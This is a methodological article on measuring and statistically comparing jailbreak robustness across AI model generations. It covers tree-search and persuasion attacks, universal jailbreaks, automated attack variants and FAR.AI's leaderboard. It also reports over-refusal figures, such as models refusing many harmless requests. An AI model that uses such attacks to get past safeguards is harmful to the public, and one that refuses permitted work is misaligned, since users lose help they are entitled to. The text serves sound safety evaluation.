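For tree search, this gives 84.1% × 10.13% = 8.52% for Opus 4.8 and 51.5% × 9.74% = 5.02% for Fable 5. The reply rate fell by 39% and the ASR among answered attempts by 4%. For persuasion, the reply rate fell by a similar amount, from about 98% to 61%, but the ASR among answered attempts fell by 78%. Missing replies therefore explain nearly all of the improvement against tree search but much less of it against persuasion, though, as noted earlier, the two models left different prompts unanswered.

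Franco counts any text as a reply, including a polite refusal, so a reply does not necessarily mean that the model complied. A paper should therefore report separately the shares of attempts that ended in no reply, a refusal, a harmless answer and a harmful answer. Two models can have the same attack success rate and differ widely in the other three shares.

An improvement that comes from refusing harmful requests is still an improvement for someone who cares only about misuse. But the model may have become more cautious about everything, and testers can find that out only by also sending it harmless requests, such as those in JailbreakBench. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 would also leave harmless ones unanswered.

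OpenAI publishes both kinds of result for biology. Its tests use invented prompts, red-teaming prompts and prompts from real use, and they exclude the monitoring systems around the model. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and harmful uses.

| Biology tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, severe requests | 10.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
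| Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | 7.9% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 15.2% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 is the best of the four models if only unsafe answers are counted. Its rate of unsafe answers to severe requests is 61% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of the gain on severe requests and refused far fewer harmless ones, but it lost most of the gain on dual-use requests.

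GPT-5.6 Sol gave more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5 and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI calls this a slight safety regression and a meaningful reduction in overrefusal. Those adjectives fit the absolute changes, which are 1.5 percentage points for severe requests and 7.2 for harmless ones. In relative terms, however, unsafe answers to severe requests rose by 36%, which few people would call slight. The percentages alone can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, because that also depends on how many people send each kind of request and how much damage one unsafe answer can do.

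OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement for Astra, meaning that the model did better on harmful requests without doing worse on harmless ones, and in this case it improved on both. If that holds, a general increase in caution can't explain the safety gain. But the harmless requests should cover the same subjects as the attacks, since a model can be overcautious only about cybersecurity. A report that cites Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks should also give a figure for harmless cybersecurity requests.

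### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers calculate an attack success rate (ASR) by fixing the attacker's budget and counting successes. They can instead measure how much effort a success takes, in expert hours, queries to the model or money, as in FAR.AI's cost estimates.

The two approaches give the same information if every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, because an attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average. At the rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, an attacker would need about 17 and 37 attempts, so a 53% lower ASR corresponds to roughly twice the effort. A fortyfold increase in effort would require the success rate per attempt to fall by 97.5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide.

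Effort is more informative than ASR when the attacker can keep trying. In the earlier example with success rates of 2% and 1% per attempt, the two models had nearly the same ASR after 500 attempts per goal. But to succeed on half of the goals, the attacker needs 35 attempts per goal with the older model and 69 with the newer one, about twice as many.

The same applies to tests by human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found one in every system they tried. Since every system was broken, they can be compared only by how much effort that took.

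The units of effort are not interchangeable. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session in which AISI's experts used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot before it gave them instructions for a biological weapon. Such an attack can take little expert time but very many queries. As attackers automate more of the work, expert hours may fall even if total effort does not.

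Papers also need to distinguish the effort testers spent from the effort a successful jailbreak required. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure shows how extensively the company searched, but an attacker might have needed much less processor time to find the first jailbreak.

Failed searches have to count as well. In Franco's study, 52% of tree-search successes against Fable 5 and 54% of those against Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps. Judged only by the number of steps in successful searches, the models would seem equally hard to break, but the search succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1. If testers give up after ten hours, they should include the result as "more than ten hours".

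### AISI's fortyfold increase in expert time

The best-known effort figure comes from the same AISI publication, which covers models released up to October 2025. For two leading systems released six months apart, AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak that drew a high rate of compliance with requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, which AISI rounds to 40.

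The two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had them, so the comparison holds attack success roughly constant. However, it covers only two systems, and AISI does not name them or say whether they come from the same company.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the AISI red team, calls the time needed for a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Given this tenfold difference between models of the same period, part of the fortyfold increase could be a difference between companies. A single model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, so the increase may not extend beyond biology.

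The ratio is also sensitive to its small starting value. If the 10 minutes had been 5 or 20, the increase would have been 84-fold or 21-fold. The seven hours also include the work of inventing a new attack, while the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the public one. Blocking one well-known attack might therefore produce much of the jump. That would be a real improvement, but it could disappear if someone published the new attack and the developer failed to block it.

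AISI attributes the progress to added layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster patching of known jailbreaks. It found that, in data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A later model from a company that invested less in safeguards could therefore be easy to break.

The comparison shows that AISI's experts found one later system far harder to break, for biological requests, than one earlier system. It does not establish an average for new models or a rate of progress, so it does not support predicting another fortyfold increase in the next six months. A careful paper would give both times, the category of request and the number of systems: "Experts needed about 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from one system, and over seven hours for another released six months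 later."

Newer figures do not extend the comparison. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. In those tests, AISI could read the conversation monitor's reasoning and see its verdicts in real time, which an ordinary attacker could not do.

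The earlier seven hours were for biology and the six hours for cybersecurity, so the two figures don't show that progress stopped. If cybersecurity was among the categories that took Davies' team about 10 minutes in 2025, six hours would be a large gain. The attackers' methods have also changed. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. No later title on AISI's list of red-team posts mentions a new comparison of expert time.

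A stronger test would have several experts each attack both generations in random order, using the same tools and time limit, and would report every individual time. It would also include more than one model from each generation to show how much the times vary among them.

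## How certain is the difference, and which test fits?

A measured improvement can be large and still be due to chance. If testers had chosen a different hundred goals, or sent the same prompts again the next day, both ASRs would have been slightly different. Confidence intervals and significance tests estimate how much of the gap between two models this variation could explain.

### What authors have to report

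NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its 16-question checklist. The seventh question is whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. Answering "no" with a reason, such as the cost of computation, is generally not grounds for rejection.

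In the guidelines under the question, NeurIPS asks authors to name the source of variation that their error bars capture, explain how they calculated the bars, and state their assumptions. It also asks them to avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

Some researchers, such as the computer scientist Ben Recht, think this already goes too far. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he complains of "statistics creep" in the checklist. The 2021 version had a single line about error bars, which he considers a reasonable way to check whether a randomized method gives stable results. The 2023 version added other information about statistical significance. His complaint applies less to jailbreak comparisons, where test sets are small and claimed gains are often only a few percentage points.

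Official guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which includes practices for analysing and reporting results. NIST called these practices preliminary and invited comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, built on the draft in its own advice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That advice leaves out both red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers little direct help with a claim that one model is harder to jailbreak than another.

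The best-known general advice concerns the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally robust. The American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) warns that researchers commonly misuse and misinterpret it. The Association for Psychological Science's *statistics organization speaks out on p values* lists the statement's six principles, including that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Reporting only "p < 0.05" is therefore a common habit that the American Statistical Association advises against.

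### An interval for one rate

The simplest 95% confidence interval for an ASR uses the standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one sample of goals to another:

ASR ± 1.96 × √[ASR × (1 − ASR) / n]

Here n is the number of goals, with one attempt at each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this type for tests with many questions. These intervals work badly when successes are rare. If attacks succeed on 1 of 100 goals, the interval runs from about −1% to 3%, even though an ASR can't be negative.

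The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate from which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that each candidate rate would produce. With p for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 100, the lower limit is 7.0%. If the true rate were 7.0%, the standard error would be about 2.55 points, and the observed 12% would be 1.96 standard errors above it.

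The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 12 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 12 of 100 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
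| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, which usually makes them a little too wide. Wilson intervals have coverage closer to 95% on average but sometimes fall slightly below it. Either is suitable for an ASR, and the choice between them matters much less than the number of goals. In an example from Beyer and colleagues with 75 successes on 150 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval still runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

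To judge whether two models differ, testers need an interval for the difference itself. Readers often check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap instead. In the table, the intervals for 20 and 12 successes overlap considerably, but the models may still differ.

### Why the same goals should be compared one by one

Suppose the rates in the table come from two generations of a model tested on the same 100 goals, with one attempt per goal. Attacks succeed on 20 goals against the older model and 12 against the newer one, including 10 goals on which they succeed against both.

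| | Newer model jailbroken | Newer model resists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model jailbroken | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Older model resists | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

An unpaired analysis uses only the totals. Adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the 8-point improvement then runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the newer model might be slightly worse.

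A paired analysis scores each goal +1 if only the older model was jailbroken, −1 if only the newer one was, and 0 if the result was the same, then averages the scores. The average is still 8 points, but its standard error is only 3.4 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 15.

The paired interval is narrower because some goals are easy to jailbreak on both models and others are hard on both. In an unpaired analysis, that variation in difficulty counts as noise, since a different sample might have contained more easy goals. But an easy goal raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller expresses this as:

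SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

The standard errors here are 4.0 and 3.2 points, and the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.58. If the correlation were zero, the formula would give the unpaired result.

McNemar's test makes the same comparison using only the 12 goals on which the models differ. If the models were equally robust, each of those goals would be equally likely to count against either one, like a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2, in either direction, occurs in 158 of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses. The exact p-value is therefore 0.039, compared with about 0.12 for an unpaired test on the totals.

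The totals alone do not determine the paired result:

| Goals jailbroken on both | Only on the older | Only on the newer | 95% interval for the improvement | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 to 13.3 points | 0.008 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.4 to 14.6 points | 0.039 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | −2.3 to 18.3 points | 0.18 |

Every row describes a drop from 20% to 12%. In the last row, the models share almost no weaknesses and pairing doesn't help. Readers can't tell which row applies if a paper publishes only the two ASRs. Authors should release the verdict for each goal, or at least the four counts. If they publish neither, readers can only do an unpaired calculation, which is too cautious if the models tend to fail on the same goals.

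A p-value of 0.039 doesn't mean the newer model has a 96.1% chance of being more robust. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the data are compatible with an improvement anywhere from barely noticeable to large.

### Many attempts per goal

Testers often make several attempts at each goal and analyse each attempt as a separate observation, which can make weak evidence look conclusive. Suppose testers repeat the example ten times at temperature 0 and get exactly the same answers. They now have 1,000 pairs of results, and the models differ on 120 of them, 100 in one direction and 20 in the other. McNemar's test would give a p-value below one in a trillion, although the repetitions added no information.

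Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. If each goal gets m attempts and the correlation between results on the same goal is r, the variance of the ASR is larger than the naive formula implies by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten attempts per goal and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. A thousand attempts on 100 goals then provide about as much information as 182 attempts, each on a different goal.

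Miller found that accounting for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on a maths test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. The size of the correction depends on the data, so testers have to calculate it.

In a jailbreak test, each goal forms a natural cluster with all its transformations and repeated attempts. Testers can average the attempts for each goal and then compare those averages in pairs. Near-duplicate goals may also form a cluster. For example, the 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in one older test set are not 24 independent tests of a model.

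### Are more attempts or more goals better?

Repeated attempts are still useful if testers analyse them correctly. Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variation between goals + random variation on each goal / K) / n

K is the number of attempts per goal. More attempts shrink only the second part, while more goals shrink both.

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on a fifth of all goals and no chance on the rest. The true ASR by attempt is then 10%.

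| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 goals, one attempt each | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 goals, five attempts each | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 200 goals, one attempt each | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 500 goals, one attempt each | 500 | 1.3 points |

Doubling the number of goals reduces the uncertainty slightly more than making five attempts at each of the original goals, and it takes fewer than half as many attempts. With 100 goals, the standard error cannot fall below 2.0 points, even with unlimited attempts. Testers still need repeated attempts to measure the ASR within a larger attempt budget, because that is a different estimand. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a statistical model for estimating such rates from few trials, and reports that five trials per task closely reproduced a reference based on 80.

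Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variation elsewhere. In one example with true-or-false questions, temperature 0 removes the random variation on each question but triples the variation between questions. The total variation is the same as for one answer per question at the normal temperature, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

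How much variation to include also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). In the example with 100 goals and five attempts each, the standard error is 2.2 points for a claim about goals of this kind but only 1.0 point for a claim about these 100 goals. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population. A paper should state which accuracy it means, because an interval calculated for the fixed benchmark doesn't support a claim about similar questions in general.

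NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's capability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in tests of 22 language models on three capability benchmarks, but it needs more assumptions. For comparing two models on the same goals, the paired calculation is easier to explain and usually enough.

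### Many categories, many chances of a false alarm

A system card may compare two models in ten categories of harm and highlight the one that changed most. If nothing has really changed and the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For the 55 subcategories in Franco's study, the chance would be 94%.

Two corrections are commonly used for this problem. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

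| Category | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In this invented example, four categories show a statistically significant difference without a correction, three under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Holm. Holm suits a strong claim about one category. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for finding possible regressions to investigate, because missing a real one also matters.

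The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so used unpaired tests. A paired analysis might find some of those three gaps significant.

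Authors can also limit the problem by choosing their main tests in advance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a named group of primary tests and gives uncorrected p-values for the others, which it labels exploratory. Readers can then tell the main results from those found by exploring the data.

In Franco's category results, the two largest increases in tree-search successes from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 are from 29 to 39 and from 80 to 94. A rough unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.3 for each. These increases are worth following up, but they would not count as established regressions even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

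### How many goals are enough?

Power is the probability that a test will find a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of goals needed per model is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 combines a 5% significance level with 80% power. To detect a fall from 10% to 5%, testers need about 430 goals per model. The requirement rises quickly as models become more robust, even if each generation halves the rate:

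| True change in ASR | Goals needed per model, unpaired |
|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | about 80 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,320 |

According to Beyer and colleagues, commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use just part of a set. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, in many cases without properly documenting how the prompts were chosen. Such sets were large enough when attacks succeeded on nearly half of all goals, but they are too small to show that the ASR fell from 4% for a strong model to 2% for its successor.

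Pairing reduces the number of goals needed. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of goals against the older model and 5% against the newer one, including 4% where they succeed against both. Testers would then need about 210 goals with pairing, instead of 430 without it. The reduction depends on the overlap, which testers can estimate from earlier results or a pilot.

Miller recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which testers need 969 to detect a three-point difference. The example reduces the variance by only a third, but pairing should halve it at the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes. Correcting this error lowers the number to about 727. The error doesn't undermine the general advice, since the right number for each comparison depends on the rates and the overlap.

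Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they find. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 5% and testers use 100 goals per model. An unpaired test has only about a 27% chance of reaching significance, and it does so only if the observed gap is about 7 points or more, although the true gap is 5. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published improvements will be too large on average. A non-significant result from a small test, however, is not evidence that the two models are equally robust.

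The difference in the paired example with 20 and 12 successes is less certain than one might infer from its p-value. If the table gave the true proportions, an exact McNemar test on a fresh set of 100 goals would reach significance only a little over half the time, so a failed replication would not be surprising.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends mainly on how the testers collected the data.

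| Data | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Same goals, one yes-or-no verdict per goal and model | Exact McNemar test and a paired interval |
| Same goals, one graded score per goal and model | Sign-flip test or bootstrap on the difference for each goal |
| Several attempts per goal | Average the attempts for each goal first, or resample whole goals |
| Different goals, or only the two totals | Unpaired test and interval |
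| Several complete runs of a randomized attack | Sign-flip test on the runs, if there are at least six |
| Several categories or pairs of models | One of the methods above, then Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg |

A sign-flip test assumes that, if two models are equally robust, which one does better on a given goal is a matter of chance. The analyst randomly flips the signs of the differences between the models' results on each goal, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. A bootstrap instead resamples the observed results with replacement to estimate how much the average varies.

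Chandrahas provides these methods, including both intervals, the corrections and the power calculation, in a free Python library. The input is a table with one row for each item, model and score, which most testing software can produce. Chandrahas checked the calculations against an established statistics package or by going through every possible case. However, the library cannot fix a mismatched comparison.

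### The Gemma tests again

Mitra's study of four Gemma generations shows what can go wrong with very few runs. Mitra used the same three random seeds for every generation, compared successive generations with a paired bootstrap, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Readers can check the results using the published standard deviations, which describe how much the ASR varied between seeds.

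| Step | Change in ASR | Published result | Exact sign-flip p | Highest possible p from a paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 to 2 | −13.9 points | p = 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 to 3 | +23.2 points | p = 0.030 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −34.8 points | Not significant | 0.25 | 0.015 |

With three pairs, there are only 2³ = 8 ways to assign the signs. In the most extreme result, all three differences have the same sign, which happens in two of the eight assignments, one in each direction. An exact two-sided sign-flip test therefore can't give a p-value below 2/8, or 0.25. The averages and standard deviations imply that all three seeds moved in the same direction at every step, so each step has a p-value of exactly 0.25. The lowest possible p-value is 0.06 with five seeds and 0.03 with six, so this test needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05.

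A paired t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. Its result depends on the three individual differences, which can't be recovered from the published averages. But the standard deviations limit how much those differences can vary, and the last column shows the highest p-values possible within that limit. A paired t-test could produce the first two published results, depending on the individual seeds. The fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would be significant under this test whatever the individual seed results were.

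The published pattern also looks odd. The fall to Gemma 4 was 50% larger than the rise to Gemma 3, and the results varied less between seeds (standard deviations of 5.7 and 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 and 5.7). Mitra attributes the fall's lack of significance to the small number of seeds, but all three steps had the same number. A simple bootstrap does not help either. When all three differences are positive, every sample drawn from them has a positive average, so the p-value would be near zero for all three steps. Such low p-values would reflect how little information three values give about variation, rather than overwhelming evidence.

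The published p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, even if correct, would not pass a Holm correction for three comparisons, where the first threshold is 0.0167. A paper that cites the study should omit the claim of significance and report that the ASR was higher for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2 with all three seeds, by 23 points on average. The evidence for the later improvement is at least as strong.

### What seed variation measures

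Running several seeds shows how much Mitra's result changes when the attack program makes different random choices, which matters because a single run might have been unusually lucky. But every run used the same pool of 400 requests, the same judge and the same copy of each model. The variation between seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing other requests, using another judge or trying another type of attack. It also doesn't show whether Google would get an equally vulnerable model if it trained Gemma 3 again.

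With a hundred seeds, Mitra could estimate very precisely how this attack performs on these requests according to this judge, but the extra seeds would not fill these gaps. To make a claim about other requests, Mitra would need an interval that also treats the requests as a sample.

A small standard deviation in the overall rate can also hide large variation within categories. Across three runs, Gemma 4's overall ASR had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, although its rate for cybercrime ranged from 2.8% to 91.7%. That swing alone should have moved the overall rate by more than ten points, so changes in other categories must have largely cancelled it out. With so few runs, the cancellation may have been luck, and a fourth run could give a noticeably different overall rate.

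### When the sample is large

Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 used 15,652 attempts per model. The naive 95% interval for the 3.0-point improvement, which treats the two attempts at each goal as independent, runs from about 2.6 to 3.5 points. If the two attempts always had the same result, the interval would widen to about 2.4 to 3.7 points, and pairing the models by goal would probably narrow it again. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the improvement under any of these calculations.

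However, the interval covers only sampling error. If the judge wrongly counted 2% of failed attacks as successes on one model and 1% on the other, the measured gap would shift by almost one percentage point, about twice the interval's margin of error. Ten times as many attempts would shrink the margin but not reduce this error.

Technical details can matter even more. Beyer and colleagues ran one suffix-search attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable set-ups, varying the template that formats the conversation, the filter for unusable characters and the model's numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt. That 14-point range on one unchanged model is more than four times the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The effect may be smaller for hosted models, whose providers fix many of these details. But in a test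 of this size, an author will gain more from checking the judge and the settings than from collecting further attempts.

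## What can be claimed when no jailbreak, or no difference, is found?

Testers of the strongest models sometimes find no successful attack, or find almost the same attack success rate for the old and new models. Papers may then report that a model "resisted every attack" or that a release brought "no regression". To support the first claim, authors need to give the highest success rate their test could have missed, and to support the second, the largest increase it could have missed.

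### The rule of three

Suppose attacks succeed on 0 of 100 goals. The simple confidence interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 100 goals would still produce no successes 37% of the time. A better upper bound is the true rate at which zero successes would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

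| Result | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there and gives an upper limit of 3.6% for 0 of 100. Papers should state whether they use a one-sided or two-sided bound.

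The rule also assumes independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same goal are not independent. Without any successes, it is impossible to estimate how strongly the attempts are correlated, so the cautious choice is to use the number of goals as n, not the number of attempts. Successes that the judge misses raise the bound further: if it catches only 75% of them, finding 0 successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

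A drop to zero can also be due to chance. Suppose attacks succeed on 3 of 300 goals against an older model and 0 of 300 against its successor. A paper could report that the new model "eliminated" jailbreaks. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that three successes, scattered at random over the 600 results, would all fall on the same model:

p = 2 × (300 × 299 × 298) / (600 × 599 × 598) ≈ 0.25

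A paired test on the same goals also gives p = 0.25, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. If no attacks succeed against the newer model, at least six must succeed against the older one for either test to give p < 0.05.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its public ranking of model safeguards in July 2026, and several of the main results are zeros. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided mostly public jailbreak methods into 67 building blocks and combined these into 1,500 attack variants. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The 360 goals include 72 in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

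They call a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in one domain (54 of 72). To save money, they first ran each variant on eight goals per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 more goals, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
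| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to find one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Expert guidance raised the share of variants that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

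FAR.AI's publicity claims more than these results support. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". But no variant was universal in biology for Grok 4.5, and a variant counts as universal if it works in a single domain. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), claims that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". But a variant could have worked on 50 of 72 goals without counting as a failure of the model. Even when Timm and colleagues sent the 360 requests in plain form, ten times each, their automated judge marked one of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to a cyber request as harmful.

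### What the zeros leave open

Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random variants means, by the rule of three, that up to 0.3% of the pool could still be universal. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible variants at more than 100 million, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. The rule does not apply to the 500 expert-guided variants because they were not a random sample.

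The $14,200 figure also comes from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries variants in random order, tests each on a few requests, and checks the promising ones on about a hundred. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works

If no variant works, the last term has no finite estimate. They therefore assume that the test could have contained up to three universal jailbreaks, or about one in 333 if 1,000 variants were tested. They conclude with 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

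This is a bound on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If one variant in 333 worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within the first 33 tries, for a tenth of the average cost. The bound also depends on the size of the test. Ten thousand failed variants would raise it to about $142,000 without any change in the model. The bound is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the two weaker models on biology, so it cannot be used to rank them.

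The "hundredfold gap" in the press release comes from comparing this bound with averages calculated differently. When Timm and colleagues apply their attacker model to Grok 4.5, the cost is between $102 and $206 in the four domains where they found universal jailbreaks. The bound is 69 to 139 times those amounts, so the gap is still large.

Judge errors make findings of zero jailbreaks less certain. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labelled answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. They argue that its error rates are similar enough across models for the comparison to hold. However, they could measure the miss rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The sample also included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none were real jailbreaks, and it included no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

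A count of zero universal jailbreaks is less reliable for biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, than for cyber threats, where it missed 11.4%. If the judge missed a third of every variant's successes in biology, a variant that worked on all 72 goals would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the same judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

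### Why the test cannot rank some generations

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard therefore provides no evidence that either newer model is more robust than its predecessor, but it also doesn't show that the two generations are equally robust. Franco found that tree search and persuasion succeeded about half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, although its testers had access that ordinary attackers lack.

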